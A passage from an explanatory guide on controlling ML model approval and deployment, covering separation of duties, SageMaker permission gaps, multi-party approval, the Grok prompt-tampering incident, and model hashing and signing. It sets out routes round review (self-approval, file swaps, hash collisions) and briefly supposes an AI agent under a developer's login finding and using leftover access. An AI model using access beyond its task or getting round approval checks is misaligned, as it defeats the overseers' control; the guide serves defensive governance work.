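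DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches. More can go wrong in a large batch, and the cause is harder to find when something does. Board members may also be too far from the work to understand what a change will do. DORA recommends review by a colleague during development, backed by automated tests, and argues that this satisfies separation of duties because the author still can't approve their own change.

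Forrester's *The New Change Management* also found in its own research that sending every change to a board, however minor, did not correlate with better availability or fewer failures. But *effective* change management correlated strongly with better availability, which suggests that the problem is reviewing every change the same way.

These are correlations, which could mislead in either direction. DORA notes that organisations often respond to unstable systems by adding approvals. If the firms with the worst software are the most likely to set up boards, a board could prevent many failures and its firm would still look no better than average. The boards could also be useless, as DORA believes. A survey can't easily distinguish these two possibilities. An experiment that randomly assigned some teams to a board would be much more convincing.

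The surveys are also about ordinary software changes, which count as failed when they disrupt the service and someone has to repair them. Version 7 would be a success by that measure because it would run without interruption, even though it would flag honest disabled claimants three times as often as other honest people. A colleague who read Ana's code would probably find nothing wrong, because the fault is in what the classifier learned.

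Approving a model also means deciding what it may be used for and who answers for the results. Software tests can't settle whether it is acceptable to investigate 69 honest people to catch one more fraud, and Ana's colleague doesn't have the authority to decide. DORA would keep boards for important business decisions like this one, which need a trade-off and higher-level sign-off. The benefits agency could follow both pieces of advice by having Ana's colleagues check routine code changes quickly and keeping Ben's and Chitra's time for new versions, uses and thresholds.

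That reply justifies having an approver, but it doesn't show that approvers do the job well. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a review of financial firms that found their boards approved over 90 per cent of the major changes they considered. Some boards had not rejected a single change in 2019. The high approval rate may mean that teams prepared carefully because they knew a board would look, or that boards approved whatever they received.

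The agency could find out which applies to its own reviewers by occasionally submitting a deliberately faulty version in a test environment where nobody can deploy it. Ana might give Ben a preprocessing file that treats monthly income as yearly, or give Chitra a report that includes the 99 per cent precision but omits how much fraud was in the sample. If either reviewer approves the faulty version, the agency learns that its reviews can miss such faults, without harming a claimant.

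## Access controls that keep developers from approving their own models

Even a careful review is useless if Ana can bypass it. The agency therefore has to decide what each account on its systems may do and check that no combination of permissions lets one person deploy a model alone.

### Clark–Wilson and the NIST controls

Businesses had this problem long before machine learning. In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They argued that military systems mostly protect secrets, while businesses care more about keeping people from corrupting their records.

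The Clark–Wilson model lets people change important data only through approved programs. An administrator keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data, with entries such as (Chitra, approve, version 7).

Clark and Wilson's rules are more precise than ordinary write access because they limit which programs each person may run. Ana and Chitra both have to change the registry, Ana to add version 7 and Chitra to approve it. If the agency gave them both write access to the registry, Ana could approve version 7 herself. Under Clark and Wilson's rules, Ana may run only the program that registers a version, and that program cannot set the status to approved.

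Somebody must also certify that each program leaves the data in a valid state, and whoever certifies a program may not run it. The list must divide duties among different people. Every program must record what it did in an append-only log. A program that takes in outside data must check the data or reject them. Ana's new files count as outside data until they pass the approval gate.

A sensible system can break the Clark–Wilson rules. In a reply to Clark and Wilson, Nash and Poland examined a widely used commercial product that protected financial transactions. It separated duties and followed a clear policy, but it did not meet the rules. The Clark–Wilson model is probably best used to find gaps.

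NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue that US federal agencies use to protect their systems, covers the same ground in two controls:

- **AC-5, separation of duties,** requires an organisation to identify and document which duties different people must hold, and to set access permissions to match.
- **CM-5, access restrictions for change,** requires it to define, document, approve and enforce limits on who can change a system.

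NIST published this revision in 2020, and its August 2025 update left both controls as they were.

AC-5 lets the organisation choose which duties to separate. An agency could satisfy it by separating purchasing from payment, without mentioning models. The control is also meant only to reduce the risk of abuse "without collusion", so it would not stop Ana and Chitra if they worked together.

CM-5 has an optional addition called dual authorization, which requires two qualified people to approve and implement a change. NIST expects both to be able to judge whether the change correctly carries out what the organisation approved, and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. Chitra could not be one of them, since she cannot tell whether an engineer has installed version 7 correctly. She accepts the risk of using the classifier when she approves it, and dual authorization would add a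 check on the installation.

### Who may do what

NIST also has a control for least privilege, the principle that each user or program gets only the access its tasks require. This example table applies the principle to the benefits agency. The deployment account belongs to the software that copies approved files to the servers, not to a person.

| Permission | Ana | Ben | Chitra | Deployment account |
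|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Register a version | Yes, as pending | No | No | No |
| Read test results | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change approval status | No | No | Yes | No |
| Write to production storage | No | No | No | Yes |
| Deploy | No | No | No | Yes, if approved |
| Edit the log | No | No | No | No |

The software adds an entry to the log whenever somebody uses one of the other permissions, but nobody can change or delete an entry.

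The seven permissions form 21 pairs. Six of these include reading test results, which changes nothing by itself. Ana needs one other pair, the permissions to train and to register. Each of the remaining 14 pairs would let one person do or hide something that should involve someone else.

| Permissions held together | What one person could do |
|---|---|
| Train or register, and change approval status | Approve their own model |
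| Train or register, and write to production storage | Replace the approved files with their own |
| Train or register, and deploy | Put their own model into service without approval |
| Change approval status and write to production storage | Approve version 7, then alter its files |
| Change approval status and deploy | Approve a version and start it before anyone can object |
| Write to production storage and deploy | Put any file into service |
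| Edit the log, and any of the other five | Remove the evidence of what they did |

Letting one person both approve and deploy is probably the least serious of these combinations. In Amazon's templates, an approval already starts a deployment. With both permissions, Chitra would still need Ana to register the version, but she could leave Ben out.

No person at the agency holds any of the 14 pairs, but the deployment account needs to both write to production storage and deploy. That makes it the account most worth stealing, so the agency should not let anyone log in to it. Anyone who can edit the deployment code controls the account indirectly. If Ana can change that code without a colleague's approval, she effectively has both permissions, even if the table shows otherwise.

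The same reasoning applies if the agency hires a contractor to build version 8. P-SSCRM, a framework for managing software supply-chain risk, recommends against letting contracted developers move their own code from development into production (*G.3.2 Separation of duties*).

### Why Ben can read the files but not change them

Ben needs the full test results, a description of the training data and a copy of all three files to run in a test environment. If he saw only Ana's report, he would be judging the results she chose to include. Giving him this access creates a privacy risk, because the evidence may include real claims and each extra reader could leak them. The agency can reduce that risk by removing names and addresses before he sees the claims.

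Giving Ben write access would undermine his review. Suppose he notices that the preprocessing file mishandles seasonal income and fixes it himself to save Ana a day. He is now one of the developers of version 7, and nobody independent has reviewed his correction. Ana's test results no longer apply to the files either. It would be better for him to report the fault and let Ana register version 8.

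Denying Ben write access also helps investigators if the files later change unexpectedly, because they can rule out both him and anyone who stole his password.

Ben still needs a separate folder where he can save his review. Ana should be able to read the review but not edit it. She should not see the claims he keeps for testing, because she might adjust the next version of the model until it did well on them without improving on other claims.

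### Enforcing the table in SageMaker

AWS controls access through policies, which list the actions a user may take and any conditions on them. In SageMaker, the action UpdateModelPackage covers most changes to a registry entry, including its description and approval status. A user who has this permission without conditions can therefore approve a model version as well as edit its description.

AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon SageMaker* lists conditions that can separate these uses. A policy can allow or deny a request based on the approval status or lifecycle stage the user requests, and on the version's current stage. The agency could allow Ana to register versions only as pending, and prevent her from editing an entry once it leaves the development stage.

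AWS gives sample policies for three roles. A data scientist can approve a model for development and submit it for quality assurance. A quality assurance specialist can approve or reject the model at that stage and submit it for production. A lead engineer decides whether it goes into production, and can also return it to development. At the benefits agency, Chitra would make the production decision, because a lead engineer may well have helped build the model.

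An agency should not copy these samples unchanged. The explanation calls the middle stage "QA" but the code calls it "Staging", so if the agency named its stage "QA", the copied policies would not let anyone complete that stage. This mistake is safe unless someone responds by giving everyone full access.

A more serious problem is that the samples restrict the lifecycle stage but not the separate approval status, which starts a deployment in Amazon's templates. AWS lets a single request set both, so the data scientist's policy, as written, seems to let Ana approve version 7 for development and set its overall status to approved in the same request. The agency should add a rule that always blocks her from setting that status to approved, then test it by trying to approve a model version from her account.

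Chitra's permission may also be too broad, since a request to change the approval status can also change the files' storage location, and AWS lists no condition that would forbid this. Following the Clark–Wilson model, the agency could write a small program that accepts only a version's hash and a decision, give that program the permission to update the registry, and give Chitra access only to the program.

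The quickest way to set up a registry is to use Amazon's ready-made policy, which AWS says lets users "catalog, manage, and deploy models". If an administrator attached it to Ana's role, she would probably hold most of the permissions the agency had meant to divide.

#### Separate accounts for development and production

An AWS account is a container for an organisation's files, services and permissions, and an organisation can have many. If development and production are in separate accounts, a mistake in Ana's permissions does not automatically give her access to the live classifier. AWS's *Patterns for multi-account, hub-and-spoke Amazon SageMaker model registry* describes two ways to move a model from a development account to a central one.

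In the push pattern, the development account writes to the central registry. AWS calls this the simplest approach, but its sample code lets the development account write model files to central storage and lets whoever starts the transfer set the approval status. Ana could register version 7 as already approved, or upload a new file under the name of an approved one. AWS recommends unique file names and storage that keeps old versions, which would help the agency recover the original but would not stop Ana from uploading a replacement.

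In the pull pattern, the central account receives a notice that a new version exists and fetches the details itself, so Ana's account needs no access to the central registry. This suits the benefits agency better. However, AWS shows how to forward notices only for versions marked as approved in the development account, where Ana may control the status. The central registry should therefore record every new version as pending, whatever its earlier status.

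Separate accounts take more work to run because staff have to manage encryption keys and permissions across both. SageMaker also stores the record of each training step in the account where that step ran, so unless someone exports those records, Ben may be unable to trace the production copy of version 7 back to its training data.

#### Approval by several people

AWS also has a Multi-party approval service, which holds a request until enough members of a team accept it, for example two out of three. In April 2026, AWS (2026) extended it to the import of root certificates, which determine what other certificates a payment system trusts. Even someone who has permission to import a root certificate needs the team's approval.

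AWS says the service covers only operations on a predefined list, so the agency should check whether that list includes the SageMaker actions it wants to protect. If it doesn't, the agency could build the same rule into its own approval program.

AWS's *How Multi-party approval works* explains that an approved operation runs with the permissions of the person who requested it. If Ana made the requests, she would need permission to deploy, and could deploy alone if somebody later switched the protection off. An operations engineer would be a safer choice to make them. AWS's *How Multi-party approval works with IAM* (2025) adds that access rules based on tags do not apply to approvers. Tagging Ana as a developer would not make the service refuse her vote, so someone has to check the approval team's membership.

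A second approver is more useful against a stolen password or a dishonest official than against a bad model. If Chitra and her deputy read the same misleading report, they will probably both accept it, and each may read it less carefully because the other is reading it too.

### Administrators and shared accounts

Whoever maintains these permissions can usually change them. An administrator could give herself Chitra's role at night, approve version 7, and remove the role before morning.

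The usual remedy is to require a second person for changes to important roles, and to send the log to a system that the administrator cannot edit. NIST recommends that the people who administer access not also administer audits. It also has controls for reviewing privileges regularly and for logging the use of powerful ones. A monthly review would miss a role that someone held for one night, so the log is more useful here. This remedy requires a second administrator and makes new employees wait for access.

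An administrator who can reset Chitra's password could also log in as her, and every record would then name Chitra. AWS addressed this weakness in its approval service in February 2026. The service now emails a six-digit code to the approver's registered address, and the approver must enter it within 10 minutes of casting a vote (AWS, 2026). This protects Chitra's vote only if the administrator cannot also read her email or change the registered address. In a small agency, the same person may manage both passwords and email.

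If four engineers share the password to a deployment service account, the log will show that the account deployed version 7 at 02:00 but not which engineer used it. A former employee may also still know the password. The agency can fix this by having engineers log in under their own names to start a deployment, after which the software obtains temporary credentials for the deployment account. AWS recommends temporary credentials over long-term keys. Setting this up takes time, and older software that expects a permanent password may stop working.

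### Emergencies and small teams

Separation of duties can cause harm when something has to change quickly. Suppose the agency introduces a new claim form on a Friday evening and version 7 starts to flag every claimant who uses it. If Chitra is on a plane and nobody else can act, the controls will block a fix, as designed, and hundreds of people may face an investigation. AWS advises against using Multi-party approval for operations that can't wait.

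Organisations usually keep an emergency account that a duty engineer can open without approval. Opening it should alert several people, and it should close automatically after a few hours. NIST's controls include automatic management of temporary and emergency accounts. Someone independent reviews what the engineer did afterwards, preferably on the next working day. This review is the main burden, and it is easy to skip once the emergency is over.

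An emergency account does not need every permission. The duty engineer could be allowed to stop the classifier or restore an approved earlier version, but not to upload new files. That would deal with most emergencies without giving anyone a way to deploy an unreviewed model. If a fault affected every approved version, however, investigators would have to choose claims without the classifier until a second person could approve a repair. The agency should also count how often engineers use the account. If they use it every week, the normal process is probably too slow and they have started to bypass it.

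A small organisation may have too few people to give each role to someone different. If Ana and Ben are the only two staff who understand classifiers, and both build them, a rule that developers can never review models would leave nobody to review them. Dynamic separation of duties is more flexible because it applies to each piece of work, so Ana and Ben may review each other's models but not their own. Nash and Poland described a real commercial example of such a policy and found that software could enforce it efficiently, although the standard government security mechanisms of the time could not do so alone.

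Amazon's sample policies would not enforce this rule, because they depend on a person's role. Someone with both the developer and reviewer roles could develop a model in one role and review it in the other. The agency could probably solve this by recording each version's developers in the registry and refusing a review from anyone on that list. It would also have to refuse versions with no developers listed and prevent developers from editing the list.

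The drawback is that Ana and Ben depend on each other's goodwill. If Ben rejects version 7 in March, he may worry about what Ana will do to his own model in April. An outside review once or twice a year would help, but it would cost money. On a small team, one illness or resignation can also block every release. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) describes a feature for sending test requests, so that an organisation can find out that an approver has left before it urgently needs their vote.

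### The unauthorised change to Grok

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok gave users of the social network X answers that included theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. Somebody had modified the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, according to a statement that xAI published two days later and VentureBeat quoted. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated the company's policies.

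xAI had a review process for such changes, but admitted that somebody had "circumvented" it. As Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* noted, the company did not disclose who was responsible. It did not explain how the person avoided the review either. Presumably, at least one account could change the live prompt without a second person's approval. In the benefits agency's terms, somebody could both write to production storage and deploy, and the review was a step that staff were expected to follow rather than the only route to the live system.

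The change affected only the prompt, so a check on Grok's weights would have found nothing wrong.

xAI announced further checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) also reported. It began to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and invited the public to comment on each change. It also promised a monitoring team that would be on duty around the clock.

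Of these measures, only the further checks would directly block another unauthorised change. Publishing the prompts is useful because it lets outsiders criticise what xAI has approved, but an employee who edits the live prompt has no reason to update the public copy. A monitoring team can shorten an incident once users have started to see the resulting answers.

There is little evidence on how well the new controls have worked, and xAI does not seem to have published anything showing whether they have since blocked an unauthorised change. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February 2025, according to The Decoder (2025), and whatever it did afterwards did not prevent the one in May. The Decoder later reported that xAI had reversed changes to Grok's prompt after Grok gave racist responses. If the company had approved those changes itself, stricter access controls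 would not have stopped them, because the failure would have been in the review.

### AI agents that use a developer's login

The permission table is based on the assumption that each login belongs to one person. That assumption is weaker when developers let AI agents write and run code for them. If an agent works under Ana's login, it can do everything she can do, and the log will record its actions as hers. An investigator who finds a change to a training script logged under Ana's name may be unable to tell whether she wrote it, read it, or didn't know about it.

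Separation of duties still helps when an agent uses Ana's login. The agent cannot approve version 7 or write to production storage, because Ana can't. But unused permissions may start to matter. Ana might have had write access to an old storage folder for years without noticing, and an agent working on a task could find and use it within minutes. The agency should therefore remove unnecessary access before it introduces agents.

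It could also give each agent its own account, with fewer permissions than the developer it works for. NIST already applies least privilege to "processes acting on behalf of users", which covers an agent reasonably well. With its own account, an agent might edit code in a test environment but need Ana to register a version. The log would then record her actions separately from the agent's. The drawbacks are more accounts to manage and more interruptions for Ana, who may start to accept the agent's requests without reading them.

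Approvers need a stricter rule. When a change needs two people, the agency should not count an agent as either of them. If Chitra let an agent use her login for routine requests, and Ana's agent could reach that login, one program could register a version and approve it. Even two separate agents may not be independent if they run on the same underlying model, since they could overlook the same fault. NIST also requires the two individuals in a dual authorization to be accountable for the change, and an agent cannot be accountable the way Chitra can.

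## How a model is hashed and signed

If the access controls fail, the agency can still use the manifest hash in Chitra's approval record, 9c41…e07b, to detect a changed file. Anyone with version 7's three files can recalculate the hash and compare it with the one she approved.

### From three files to one root hash

Hashing and signing a model takes four steps. H stands for a hash function, here SHA-256, whose output is 256 bits long.

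1. Hash each file: *h*ᵢ = H(fileᵢ).
2. Write each file's path and hash into a manifest, in a fixed order and format.
3. Hash the manifest to get a single value for the whole model, the root hash: *r* = H(manifest).
4. Sign the manifest with a private key.

Version 7's manifest might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes.

| Path | Hash |
|---|---|
| config.json | 3fa2…b81c |
| preprocess.py | a960…17de |
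| weights.bin | e5b7…04f9 |

The hash of this list is the root hash, 9c41…e07b. The order and format have to be fixed because a hash depends on every byte. If Ben's software listed the weights first, or added a space after each path, he would get a different root hash from the same three files and raise a false alarm. The list includes paths so that swapped files can be detected. If the agency kept a separate configuration file for each district and someone exchanged two of them, the set of hashes would be the same, but those two hashes would be listed with the wrong paths.

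Suppose an engineer lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.60, which changes one character in one file.

| Value | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of weights.bin | e5b7…04f9 | e5b7…04f9 |
| Hash of preprocess.py | a960…17de | a960…17de |
| Hash of config.json | 3fa2…b81c | c07d…6e35 |
| Root hash | 9c41…e07b | 1b8e…d942 |
| Ana's signature | Valid for the manifest | Not valid for the new manifest |

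The root hash reveals that something changed, and the manifest shows which file it was.

If the engineer also replaces the hash in the manifest, Ana's signature no longer matches the manifest, and he can sign the new one only as himself. According to CoSAI, a verifier should check the signer and the signature, then recompute the hash of each file on disk and compare it with the manifest.

The check should also look for extra files, since a file that isn't in the manifest has no hash to compare. Some exceptions are normal, and IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* tells users checking Granite language models to ignore the folder that holds the download's version history. But anyone could change an ignored file without affecting the check's result, so the software that runs the model must never read from that folder.

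### What it would take to fake a match

An outsider who wants to replace version 7's weights without changing the manifest needs a different file with the hash e5b7…04f9. A hash function's ability to withstand this attack is called second-preimage resistance. Each attempt has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of succeeding, so a brute-force search would take about 2²⁵⁶ (roughly 10⁷⁷) attempts. A known shortcut for very long files reduces this to roughly 2²²⁵ for a 140 GB file, which is still too many to be practical.

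Ana would have an easier task than an outsider, because she makes the files. She could try to prepare a harmless weights file and a biased one with the same hash, give Ben the harmless one, and swap them after Chitra's approval. Such a pair is called a collision, and any shared hash would do. Among *k* files there are about *k*²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with a probability of 1 in 2²⁵⁶, so Ana would have a fair chance of a match after about 2¹²⁸ files. That is the square root of the number an outsider would have to try, but a machine that computed 10²¹ hashes a second would still need about 11 billion years.

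A developer chooses the files that the reviewer tests, so independent approval depends on collision resistance, the weaker of the two properties. Older hash functions lose this property first. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash, although nobody could yet make a new file match the hash of an existing one. A registry that still used SHA-1 might stop an outsider from replacing an approved file, but not a determined developer. The figures for SHA-256 assume that nobody finds a weakness in the function.

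They also apply only to the full hash. The shortened hashes printed here show eight characters, or 32 bits, and an ordinary laptop could probably find an altered configuration file that matched all eight within an hour. Chitra should use software to compare all 64 characters, even if her screen shows only a few.

### One signature for many files

Most models contain several files, and a developer could sign each one separately. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that people could then mix signed files that were never meant to work together. If Ana had signed every file of versions 6 and 7 separately, an engineer could combine version 7's weights with version 6's preprocessing file. Every signature would be valid, but Ben would never have tested the combination.

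The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model signing library in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*) and formalised its signing format two months later. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature file that covers a whole set of weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. The file sits beside the model, so nobody has to repackage the model or change its format.

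The signature file stores the manifest in a "statement", a standard format for claims about software. An envelope holds the statement and its signature, and an outer bundle adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate. Red Hat demonstrates the library by signing a Granite model with about 2 billion parameters. Verification succeeds at first, but it fails with a "Signature mismatch" error after Red Hat deletes the model's configuration file, even though the weights are unchanged.

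For very large models, CoSAI suggests hashing portions of each file separately, so that a computer can hash many at once. Separate hashes also let users check only the files they need when a publisher offers the same model in several formats. But hashing a file in portions gives a different result from hashing it whole, so the signer has to record the method and the verifier has to repeat it, as the steps in hsiangjenli's tutorial *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool* show.

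### Keys, certificates and Sigstore

The library offers several ways to sign, and the main difference between them is how a verifier learns whose signature it is.

| Method | What the verifier relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Key pair alone | A public key obtained in advance | The key carries no name, and a thief can use a stolen key until verifiers stop trusting it |
| Self-signed certificate | A certificate obtained in advance | Anyone can make one with Chitra's name on it |
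| Certificate from an authority | The authority's check of the signer's identity | The authority can make a mistake, and a thief can still steal the key |
| Sigstore identity | The signer's login provider, and Sigstore's certificates and log | Anyone who can log in as the signer can sign |

Sigstore is a free signing service that removes the need to manage long-lived keys. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the signer first logs in through an identity provider. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a key to that identity and stays valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, and the signer receives proof that the log contains them. A verifier can use that proof years after the certificate has expired.

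An insider who took over Chitra's login could still sign a model as her. The signature would leave a public entry in the log, but somebody would have to be watching for it. Sigstore therefore slightly overstates the log's benefit when it says that monitoring prevents a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them. The agency could send Ben an alert whenever an entry appeared under Chitra's address, and ask her whether she had signed anything that day. If it didn't want outsiders to see who approves its models and when, it could run a private Sigstore service, which the OpenSSF format also allows.

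IBM has used two of these methods. Users verify its Granite models up to version 4.2 with a Sigstore identity, and those from version 5.0 onwards with a certificate that traces back to DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority. IBM still calls model signing experimental and warns of breaking changes. An agency that checks signatures automatically would have to update its rules when a developer switched methods, or it would reject genuine models.

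OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes another variant, a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, in which the site signs each model under the uploader's identity during the upload. Access rules limit who may sign for an organisation. This is convenient for uploaders, who barely notice the signing. However, CoSAI claims that signing prevents a compromised distributor from altering a model undetected, and this design weakens that protection, because an attacker who controls the site could presumably sign an altered model in the uploader's name.

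#### Why short RSA keys are no longer safe

RSA is a widely used signature method whose public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who finds the two primes can calculate the private key and sign as its owner. On 19 September 2026, Weis published the prime factors of an 896-bit challenge number in *RSA-896* (2026). He had found them with the help of the AI model Claude. The previous record, 862 bits, had stood for 16 days, according to Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

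Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that an 862-bit key offers 74 bits of security, so breaking it takes about 2⁷⁴ steps. Finding a SHA-256 collision takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, 18 quadrillion times as many. If Chitra signed with a key that short, an attacker would try to break the key instead of looking for a hash collision.

Keys of 1,024 bits also look weak. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "RSA"*, describes researchers who forged 1,024-bit signatures without finding the private key, using 1,380 core-years over five months. Their attack works only on signatures without padding, the extra formatting that real systems normally add. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that in November the agents found ways to make such forgeries and factor keys with less computing. Kovacs adds that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.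 The agency should reject anything shorter, and 3,072 bits would be a sensible choice for approvals that it may have to defend in ten years.

### Three kinds of signed claim

A signature can support very different claims about a model, and CoSAI sorts them into three categories.

| Kind of claim | Example for version 7 | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | "Version 7 has the root hash 9c41…e07b" | The model may be bad, or someone may have altered it before Ana signed |
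| Provenance | "This training script, run on these claims, produced version 7" | The data may be biased, or the record may be false |
| Property | "Version 7 caught 85 per cent of known frauds in this test" | The test may have been unrepresentative or badly run |

Such a signed claim is called an attestation, which SLSA's *Software attestations* defines as an authenticated statement about a piece of software. SLSA intends attestations mainly for programs that apply an organisation's rules automatically. For example, such a program could refuse any model without a property claim from Ben.

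Integrity claims are the easiest to check, because anyone with the files can recalculate the hashes. Property claims take more work, but someone else can repeat the original test if they have the data. Provenance claims can be hard to confirm, even when everyone is honest.

Many people run "quantized" copies of language models, which are compressed by storing each weight in fewer bits, for example about 4 instead of 16. Usually someone other than the developer makes the copy, and the developer's signature doesn't cover it. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded repositories on Hugging Face that use a popular format for such copies. None fully recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings, so an outsider couldn't repeat the compression and be sure of getting the same file.

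They then tried to recreate eight compressed files from four of the repositories. They succeeded with one using only the information on the models' pages. After they supplied a compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the model, they recreated seven on standard PC processors and five on the ARM processor they tested. The compiler setting controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. That tiny difference changed some of the stored weights, so two honest people could compress the same model and get different hashes. Fixing the setting removed the differences between the platforms in their main comparison and had a negligible effect on quality.

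Checking that a compressed file is close to the expected one is not enough to rule out sabotage. Liu and Tsai found that a statistical test for closeness could detect damage spread evenly through the weights, but that a targeted edit could evade it. A signature from the person who made the copy is not enough either, because they could sign a sabotaged copy just as easily.

The simplest way for an agency to run a compressed model is probably to treat the compressed copy as a new version. Ben tests the compressed file, and Chitra's approval includes its hash. It then matters much less whether anyone can recreate the file, though provenance would still help if Ben suspected a hidden fault that his tests might miss.

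### Turning Chitra's approval into a signed claim

Chitra's approval can use the same format. *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, by the GitHub user ralphbean, describes attestations whose subject is a model's root hash and whose remaining content depends on the kind of claim. For version 7, the subject would be that version's root hash, and the remaining content would be Chitra's decision, its scope and expiry date, and the hashes of Ana's test report and Ben's review, all taken from Chitra's approval record. Chitra would then sign the whole statement.

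The approval should be a separate statement from Ana's manifest. She has to sign the manifest before Ben starts his review, and adding the approval to it later would invalidate her signature. Each person then signs only what they are responsible for, and all the statements refer to the same root hash.

The approval gate can then make its own decision instead of trusting the status in the registry:

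1. It recalculates the root hash from the files it is about to deploy.
2. It looks for a review of that root hash with Ben's signature.
3. It looks for an approval of the same root hash with Chitra's signature, and checks that the approval lists Ben's review.
4. It checks the permitted scope and the expiry date.
5. If anything is missing or doesn't match, it stops.

The registries described earlier would let Ana register version 7 as already approved. The gate would still reject it, because she cannot produce Chitra's signature.

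Whether someone else can approve a model as Chitra depends on where her key is stored. If it is in a file on the build server, Ana may be able to use it. If the registry signs for Chitra whenever someone clicks "Approve" in her account, the registry's administrators can probably approve models too. A smart card or similar device that never releases the key is safer, and OpenSSF's library supports such devices, according to the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*. Ana would then need Chitra's card and its PIN. Chitra can lose the card, so the agency needs a deputy with a separate one.

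The gate also needs a list of the people whose signatures it accepts. Anyone who can edit that list can add their own key and approve models with valid signatures. The agency should therefore protect the list as carefully as the keys and require a second person's consent for every change.

Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, warns that if a check accepts anything a trusted person has ever signed, an attacker who controls the storage can substitute an older signed model. Version 6 would pass such a check even if Chitra had withdrawn it because of a serious fault. Kliukovkin recommends that the check specify the model's name and, where possible, its version, as well as the signer. The gate should also consult a current list of withdrawn approvals, because Chitra can't erase a signature that other people have already copied.

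### What it costs to hash a large model

Version 7 is small enough to hash in a moment, but a large language model can exceed 100 GB. Kliukovkin timed SHA-256 on files the size of models with about 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, using a cloud server with eight virtual processors, 32 GB of memory and a fairly slow disk.

| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
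| Hash during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hash after the download | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing during the download added almost no time, because the processor could hash data faster than it arrived. Hashing the 140 GB afterwards added about 20 minutes, or 53 per cent. Most of that was probably spent rereading the files, which would take about 18 minutes at the disk's rated speed. The smaller files fitted in memory, so the second pass was much faster.

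An agency that downloads a model once can hash it in very little time. The time matters more if the agency wants to check the weights every time a server loads them. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. Their system, Sentry, hashes the model on the graphics processor (GPU) that will run it.

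A standard SHA-256 calculation is hard to run in parallel because each step needs the result of the previous one. Sentry instead divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes many of them at the same time. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats the pairing until one root hash remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. GPT2-XL has about a million blocks, so the tree needs only about 20 rounds of pairing.

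Gan and Ghodsi compared an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU with a 64-core AMD Threadripper PRO processor. Sentry's fastest design was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the ordinary method, with the largest gain for GPT2-XL hashed with SHA-3. If the 26 seconds was also measured with SHA-3, Sentry reduced it to about a tenth of a second. With SHA-256 the gain on that GPU was at most 30-fold, because modern processors have special instructions for it. Signing the result took another 9 milliseconds.

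The comparison probably overstates the GPU's advantage somewhat, because the baseline hashed the model in sequence, which would leave most of the 64 cores idle. Hashing portions in parallel, as CoSAI suggests, should narrow the gap. GPT2-XL is also small by current standards. Sentry's root hash differs from a standard SHA-256 hash of the same weights, so Ben would have to record a Sentry hash during his review if the servers were going to check one later.

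Sentry can also hash each layer of a neural network separately, though this is slower. If a developer said that an update had changed only the last two layers, Ben could confirm it by comparing the hashes. He would still have to test the new version, because a change to two layers can alter every answer.

### Which publishers sign their models

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of signed models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs all the Granite 4.0 models it publishes on Hugging Face.

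These publishers account for a small share of downloads. Hugging Face hosted more than 590,000 models when *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined it, and it had no stated policy on signing. Maven Central, a large collection of Java software, has required signatures since 2005. A similar rule at Hugging Face would probably increase adoption more than further improvements to the format would.

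A count of signatures would not show how many people check them. Kliukovkin writes that enforcing signature checks when a server downloads a model is still a manual process, and has proposed building enforcement into KServe, a widely used system for running models. As of July 2026, KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal.

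## Comparing hashes before and after deployment

A signed manifest protects version 7 only if a person or program compares the files with it. The benefits agency can do this at six points between the end of Ana's training run and the classifier's daily use.

| When | Hashes compared | Who holds the reference | On a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training | The files Ana is about to test, and the files the training job wrote | The training system's log, which Ana cannot edit | Ana discards the copy and fetches the original |
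| At registration | The files the registry received, and Ana's signed manifest | Ana, through her signature | The registry refuses the version |
| At approval | The registered version, and the version Ben tested | Ben, through his signed review | Chitra does not sign, and Ben repeats his tests |
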